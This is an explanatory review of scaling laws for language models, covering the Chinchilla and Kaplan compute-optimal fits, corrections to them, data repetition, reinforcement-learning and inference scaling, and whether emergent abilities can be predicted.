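"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated in three ways how the best model size grows with compute. The first method took the lowest loss that any training curve had reached at each level of compute. The second fixed compute at nine levels, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. At a fixed level, a small model lacks capacity and a large one gets too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. The third fitted a single formula to all the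 runs. With C as compute, the three methods found that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46. A hundredfold increase in compute should therefore go into roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model also from DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard collection of text and scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0.

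This was a demanding test because Gopher's compute was almost 200 times the highest of the nine levels. It compared only two model sizes, though, so it shows that 70 billion parameters were better than 280 billion but not that 70 billion was the best choice. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, and its larger training set may have included more of the test text.

### The loss formula and the best split

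The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with a limited number of updates. As a model of fixed size is trained on more data, its loss levels off at E + A/N^a.

The best split follows from the formula and the rule C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, D equals C/(6N), so the loss depends only on N:

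L = E + A × N^(−a) + B × (6N/C)^b

At the best N, the slope of L with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that slope by N gives the condition

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At this point, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more data. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/(bB))^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Putting these values back into A/N^a and B/D^b makes both terms shrink by the same power of C:

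L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla team later confirmed. Its formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two methods supported the 20 that Chinchilla had used. The new fit also implies about 20:

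L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

The corrected formula gives these losses, in nats per token:

| Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

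Gopher's loss is higher than Chinchilla's because Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. The last model has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, so it takes a hundred times the compute. Its loss is 0.088 nats, or 4.4 per cent, lower than Chinchilla's, and perplexity falls from about 7.2 to 6.6.

The same drop is 56 per cent of the loss above the irreducible minimum. With these coefficients, ab/(a+b) is 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts this reducible loss by about 34 per cent, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Both percentages are correct, but neither measures the gain in ability.

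The split between reducible and irreducible loss is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss E with a standard error of 0.03, while the largest model in the table has a reducible loss of only 0.069. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated E at 1.69. With their original coefficients, the same hundredfold increase would lower the loss by 0.115 nats instead of 0.088.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

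Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started with settings close to Kaplan's, changed them step by step, and analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They measured the exponent, which is the power of compute with which the best number of parameters grows, on a large collection of web pages.

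| Settings | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Including the last layer in the count | 0.71 |
| With a shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| With learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| With optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens, understates compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. This makes the smallest models appear far smaller than they are, which exaggerates how fast the best model size grows with compute.

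The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues made it about 1.6 billion tokens long for every model size, although the best training length for the smallest models was about that or less. These models therefore needed extra data to get past the warm-up. A fixed batch of about half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the loss considerably but barely changed the best split of compute between model size and data.

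Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embedding tables, and got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78 with two different sets of coefficients. They then trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

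Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss to a power of compute, which would approach zero as compute grows, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues fitted only the part above E. Without E, the exponent depends on the range of model sizes tested. A plain power law through the losses of the 70-billion and 700-billion-parameter models in the example would have an exponent of only about −0.01.

The two studies weigh the causes differently, but every cause they identify mainly distorts the results for small models. Kaplan and colleagues measured a clean straight line over many orders of magnitude, and it still led to poor advice about much larger models.

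### How much tuning a scaling law needs

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked whether small models are too unreliable for such studies. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they trained models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and used the best results.

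With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared at 64 combinations but predicted larger models poorly. It became accurate only at 256. How parameters were counted had mattered a lot in the earlier dispute, but it made little difference once the models were well tuned.

Small models need a long search because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would find such a combination about 28 per cent of the time for the small model and 73 per cent for the larger one. A study that tries only a few settings at each size will overstate the small models' losses, often by different amounts at different sizes, and may miss the scaling law.

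Even with careful tuning, long extrapolations can be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, and far from the data the predicted loss is almost entirely E. When they compared two transformer designs, one was better at every size where the fits were reliable. The other appeared to overtake it at much larger sizes if each design had its own E, but not if they shared the same E.

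The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. On one set of training runs, the new formula and Chinchilla's each explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss. But when used to predict the loss of models larger than those in the fit, Chinchilla's formula had about three times the error of the new one. A close fit to existing models is weak evidence that a formula will hold for larger ones.

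### Repeating the data

The formula assumes that every token is new, so a developer who runs out of text can't simply count a second pass as more data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the Chinchilla formula to repeated data, based on a large set of controlled experiments. Repetition helped, but each further pass helped less. The extended formula replaces D with an effective number of tokens:

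D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/R))

where U is the number of different tokens and R is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R were 15, four passes over 1 trillion tokens would be worth about 3.7 trillion new ones, and sixteen passes about 10.5 trillion. However many passes the developer made, the total would never exceed (1 + R) × U, or 16 trillion. Adding computer code to the training text can stretch a limited supply further, by about a factor of two in those experiments.

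*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data will become the limiting factor, because the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. One possible response is to change the training task. Many diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. Each pass can hide different tokens, so a repeated passage still gives the model something new to predict. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the repeated-data formula to compare diffusion and autoregressive models, and concluded that diffusion has the advantage when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

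### Training past the optimum

Developers now routinely train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main run, or about 172 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer may have a slightly higher loss, but it needs less compute each time someone uses it.

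The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Its coefficients come from different data and a different tokenizer than Olmo's, so the losses here are not Olmo's actual losses.

| Choice | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's sizes | 32 | 5.5 | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1.970 |
| Best split of the same compute | 99 | 1.8 | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1.958 |
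| Least compute for the same loss | 79 | 1.4 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.970 |

With the same training compute, a model with three times the parameters would have had a loss only 0.012 nats lower. An optimally trained model could match the 32-billion-parameter model's loss with about 35 per cent less training compute, but it would have 79 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, the smaller model saves about 9.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token it processes. After about 4 trillion tokens, these savings equal the extra compute used to train it. A model with millions of users could process that many tokens quickly, but one built for a single experiment might never do so.

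This practice makes it harder to judge progress from parameter counts, because a newer model may be smaller than its predecessor yet have taken more compute to train.

### Why a power law?

Even a learner that only memorises can produce a power law. Suppose each example requires one fact from a long list, and the probability that it requires the k-th most common fact is proportional to 1/k². After n examples, the learner has probably seen the facts with a probability above 1/n, which are roughly the √n most common. The probability that the next example requires a fact it hasn't seen is then proportional to 1/√n, a power law with an exponent of −0.5.

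The curve is flatter if rare facts make up more of the text. With probabilities proportional to 1/k^1.1, the same argument gives an exponent of about −0.09, close to the −0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for data. On this view, language models improve slowly because text contains many rare facts. The agreement is only weak support, however, because *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a simple model that can produce a power law with any exponent, and such a model can fit nearly any measurement.

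Another explanation treats a network as an approximation to an unknown smooth function. Dividing a space with d dimensions into N equal cells makes each cell's width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the width, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many cells. Data that vary in many independent ways would therefore give a small exponent. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) says that analyses of this kind rigorously explained the power law but did not explain why the error levels off.

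Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to theoretical results that suggest values of about 0.5 for both a and b, well above the measured values. Researchers still have to fit the exponents to each new kind of data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviewed earlier studies and found that most had judged the power law's fit by eye, without statistical tests or comparisons with other formulas. It called the power law no more than a good candidate.

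### How the evidence compares with that for GANs

The best scaling experiment for GANs is the one on GAT, the transformer GAN that researchers trained at four sizes. The evidence for language models is much broader:

| | GANs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | FID of generated images | Loss on held-out text |
| Data behind the main fit | 4 points | Over 400 models (Hoffmann and colleagues) |
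| Range of compute | About 36-fold | About 2,000-fold (Porian and colleagues) |
| Independent checks | None known | Several |

Porian and colleagues reproduced the Chinchilla exponent with their own models and two other datasets, and Pearce and Song did so with very small models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite two more studies that support roughly equal growth in parameters and data, although one of them found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. These checks matter because they showed that Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's published coefficients were wrong, even though both looked precise. The GAT exponent hasn't been tested this way.

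GAT's exponent of −0.456 is steeper than the −0.178 for the reducible loss of language models. But FID and loss are different quantities, and the GAT fit doesn't include a minimum value, so the exponents don't show that GANs benefit more from compute.

Loss is a better measure than FID, but it can still mislead when researchers compare different kinds of model. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of language model with 1.7 billion parameters. One diffusion model had a worse perplexity than an ordinary LLM but, after fine-tuning, scored higher on a test of school mathematics. Their diffusion models followed scaling laws similar to those of ordinary LLMs, so such laws don't depend on predicting tokens left to right.

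Tuning affects the scaling evidence for both GANs and language models. GAT-B's FID more than tripled when its developers trained it at the next smaller model's learning rate, and BigGAN became less stable as it grew. Language models, by contrast, became easier to tune with size in the experiments by Lourie and colleagues. Even so, their scaling law disappeared when the search was too short, so the lack of a clear law in earlier GAN studies doesn't prove that GANs scale irregularly. Lucic and colleagues searched widely for good GAN settings, but with essentially one network size. A similar search at several sizes would show how much of the irregularity comes from poor settings and how much from training two networks against each other.

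## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale as predictably?

Researchers have also fitted scaling curves to reinforcement learning (RL), but over narrower ranges of compute than for pretraining and with more exceptions. They usually plot the pass rate, the share of a model's answers that a checker accepts. The pass rate can't exceed 1, and it may level off well below that during a training run.

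### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on the first large study of this kind. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), they trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with checkable answers, starting from a method close to GRPO. They set aside 1,000 questions from the same collection and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 updates. The average pass rate R followed

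R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the RL compute in GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness. With B = 1, going from 20 to 80 per cent of the gain takes 16 times the compute. With B = 1.7, it takes about 5 times.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, and got a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run stayed close to the predicted curve.

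They also tried a power law of the kind used for pretraining, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the same data, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually answers every question correctly. The run levelled off near 0.65. When they left out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

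The two formulas agree late in training. When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve is approximately

R ≈ A − (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

which is a power law. Earlier on, the S-curve is still passing through its steep middle, where a power law has the wrong shape. The power law gave the right ceiling only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the high-compute part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. By then a developer has already paid for most of the information that the forecast was supposed to provide.

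Predicting the second half of the run was also easier than the doubling in compute suggests. By the fitted values for this run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. That doubling therefore added only about 5 per cent of the gain, whereas one near the midpoint would have added about 29 per cent.

### What raises the ceiling

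The ceiling applies to one model, dataset and training recipe, so developers can raise it by changing any of these. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options they had tested into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied it:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
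| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, so all three changes had a real effect. Larger batches and longer answers slow early progress. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 90 per cent of its gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had made only 37 per cent of its own. A developer who compared short runs could therefore choose the recipe with the lower ceiling. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the RL compute.

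In early tests, changing the loss function and using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised the ceiling. The change in precision alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different token probabilities, and RL is sensitive to this mismatch because its updates depend on the ratio of the two probabilities.

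Other choices mostly affect how quickly a run approaches its ceiling. They include how the software averages the loss over answers of different lengths, and whether it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards for a single question or for the whole batch.

Khatri and colleagues give conflicting accounts of two further choices. They list the order and selection of questions among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in an early test, dropping questions that the model already answered correctly at least 90 per cent of the time raised the ceiling. The second choice is the method for generating new answers while training continues. It mostly affected speed in the main comparison, but they describe it in an appendix as one of the few choices that move the ceiling.

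Part of the confusion comes from testing each choice in two settings. Adding an improvement to the original, weaker recipe often raised the ceiling, but removing any single improvement from the finished ScaleRL recipe mainly slowed training and left the ceiling within the margin of error. The improvements seem to compensate for one another, so a low ceiling may come from a fault that any of several changes could fix.

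Predictions also require a stable run. The GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. Even in stable runs, gains on held-out questions didn't always carry over to separate benchmarks. With small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out questions kept rising.

### How pretraining affects the gains from RL

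Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both stages of training. They used chess because doing this with full-sized LLMs would have cost too much. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model got a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct.

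For RL, they used four model sizes and 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The pass rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty followed

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀( C / C_ref )

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference level. The function f gives the pass rate at the reference level, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

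Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and the correlation strengthened with more RL. The rank correlation between loss and pass rate went from −0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to −0.99 at 10^20. (A value of −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite.) Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. A developer can therefore get some idea of how well a model will respond to RL before starting RL.

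The best share of compute to use for RL grew with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5 to 32 per cent. RL did little for a weakly pretrained model, because the model seldom found a solution to learn from.

This applies to a model's first attempt. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL barely improved the larger models, and using the same compute for pretraining often helped more. RL made the model likely to choose some correct moves that the fine-tuned model had almost never chosen, but on hard puzzles it also reinforced wrong moves.

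To check the pattern outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied RL to versions saved at different points, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Versions with a lower loss again improved faster and did better after RL. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model size, far smaller than a frontier LLM. The chess formula also can't hold indefinitely, because a straight line in log C eventually gives a pass rate above 1. They used it because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling.

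### How far the curves extrapolate

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on questions like those used in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested forecasts for other kinds of task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted the S-curve and a straight line in log C to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350 updates, by which point total compute had nearly doubled.

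Both formulas fitted the first 200 updates closely, explaining over 99 per cent of the variation on average. They gave different predictions for later updates, and the early data couldn't show which would be right. The run on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while the run with coding problems flattened out, as the S-curve predicted.

Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks and the average over all benchmarks remained reliable up to double the compute. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable, and individual benchmarks were noisier than the average. The study included only two runs of one base model, so it doesn't show how much further the mathematics forecasts would hold.

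Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation for these curves. In their model, an LLM first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL mainly makes successful strategies more likely. They proved that the resulting pass rate is close to both formulas over a limited stretch of training. This explains why both can fit so well but gives no reason to trust either far outside the fitted range.

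In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated further, using game-playing agents instead of language models. They trained agents for two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP and predicted the results of runs with 10 and 100 times the largest budget. The average game score extrapolated poorly because it doesn't rise steadily as an agent learns. An agent may practise for a long time without scoring and then suddenly gain many points.

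They therefore compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. In Starpilot, the rating rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute should win about 80 per cent of the comparisons. At 100 times the compute, the forecasts were about 80 points too high in both games. An agent with the predicted rating would have beaten the actual agent 61 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent that an accurate forecast would imply.

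The trend in Craftax was smooth overall but had an irregularity. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think that the agents were giving up fighting enemies to learn a more rewarding skill, entering a dungeon. In their explanation, this freed the capacity used for fighting, so the larger network had no advantage, while the smaller one benefited from more practice for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law covers all RL tasks.

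### Longer reasoning

Developers can also increase test-time compute, the compute a trained model uses while answering. One way is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI made this approach prominent in September 2024 with its first reasoning model, o1, and two charts of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One chart plotted accuracy against RL compute, and the other plotted it against test-time compute.

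In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford analysed the charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, whereas the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. On both charts, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ord found about the same slope for inference in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

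A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required, so it isn't evidence of efficient reasoning. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that making many attempts can produce a similar line, so the o1 charts can't show how much better the model's reasoning was than brute force.

The line must also flatten eventually, and sometimes it does so early. Ord notes that some models level off below 80 per cent on some benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports diminishing returns and a plateau beyond a certain number of tokens.

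### Repeated attempts

The other way to use test-time compute is to let the model answer the same question many times. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 92 per cent of the time. But if nobody can tell which answer is right, picking one of the 50 at random still gives a 5 per cent chance of success.

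Repeated sampling may be unreliable even with a fairly good checker. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, 50 attempts produce 2.5 right answers and about 2.4 wrong ones that pass the check, so an accepted answer is right only about 51 per cent of the time. Making 500 attempts would produce more accepted answers, but the same share would be wrong. Repeated sampling therefore works best where checks are nearly perfect, as with formal proofs or programs that have thorough tests.

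Choosing the most common answer from many attempts requires no checker. It improved R1-Zero's AIME score, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the right answer comes up 5 per cent of the time and one wrong answer comes up 10 per cent of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

An average success rate can also make repeated attempts look more promising than they are. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on BoxNet, a reasoning task, the base Qwen3 model succeeded in 3.8 per cent of single attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 34 per cent of them. It would have solved practically all of them if its chance per attempt had been 3.8 per cent on every problem, so on most problems its chance must have been far lower.

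RL on mathematics raised the two BoxNet figures to 9.9 and 51 per cent. On mathematics benchmarks, RL usually increased the number of problems solved in one attempt but reduced the number solved within 1,024 attempts. One possible reason is that RL made the attempts more alike. When Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

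### The dispute over inference cost

A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025), Ord argued that early reasoning models owed most of their improvement to spending more on inference. Accuracy on the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark rose by 34 percentage points. RL with reasoning of the same length accounted for 6 of those points, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, at 30 times the cost per answer.

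Ord estimates from the slopes in OpenAI's charts that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He suggests this is partly because RL provides far less information per unit of compute than next-token prediction, since the model may get only a single reward for an answer thousands of tokens long.

Ord argues that scaling RL has so far added little to total training compute because developers started with so little RL. If RL takes 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by only about 9 per cent. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before it required too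 much compute. After that, he expected further gains to depend mostly on inference.

The 10,000-fold figure depends on how one reads the charts. In one, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 4,300 times the compute. A later chart shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times. Both readings support the claim that RL was much less efficient than inference in these models, but they don't establish a precise ratio.

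Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter essay *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It questions the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on a few points from one company's charts and because training methods have probably improved since. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's slope also doubled, RL compute would need to grow only 100-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. But those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they don't show that OpenAI's slope doubled.

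Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold over a full year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

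If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later. If they fell fivefold each year, it would still cost $2,000. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks but can be less robust elsewhere, and there may be a minimum size for a generally capable model.

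Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that inference cost should be measured relative to the cost of human labour. If a person charges $50 an hour, a model that completes a one-hour task for $1 and a ten-hour task for $10 uses ten times as much inference on the longer task, but costs 2 per cent of what the person would charge for either. On this view, inference becomes a burden only if better performance requires a growing share of the human cost. Ord's token counts on fixed benchmarks measure such an increase because the questions stay the same size, whereas a model's total inference bill can grow simply because it takes on larger jobs.

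Ord and Epoch AI are also partly describing different costs. Ord looks at the cost of the most capable models when they come out, and Epoch AI looks at the later cost of matching them. Both can be right if developers keep using cheaper inference to attempt harder tasks. If each year's hardest tasks take ten times as much inference as the last year's while the cost of a given ability falls tenfold, work at the frontier doesn't get cheaper. Spending data are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that token prices had fallen while usage and total corporate spending on AI had risen.

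## Does a lower loss mean new abilities, and can they be predicted?

Developers can forecast a language model's loss fairly well, but users care about what the model can do. Forecasting that also requires predicting task scores from the loss, and the relationship between the two is much less regular. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well.

### Emergent abilities

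*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results, including a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on this test over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters).

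Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or next-token training was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which was also trained to predict the next token, scored above chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so next-token training did not rule out the ability.

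The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump usually comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

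whole-answer accuracy = p^10

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole-answer accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90 |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the average number of wrong tokens from five to two but adds only 11 percentage points to whole-answer accuracy. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token on average but adds about 55 points. A smooth fall in the loss can therefore produce a sudden rise in whole-answer accuracy.

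Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will usually get none right on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily with size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two of 39 scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the correct one.

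The formula is an approximation, because errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Wei and colleagues had also anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, while the scores stayed flat. But they thought a lack of partial credit couldn't fully explain emergence, since many emergent abilities show up on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

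A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the model still gets the question wrong if another option is above 0.30. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one.

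The jump is real for users whatever its cause, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' results mainly undermine the claim that the jump could not have been predicted.

### Abilities that appear below a threshold of loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or number of training tokens.

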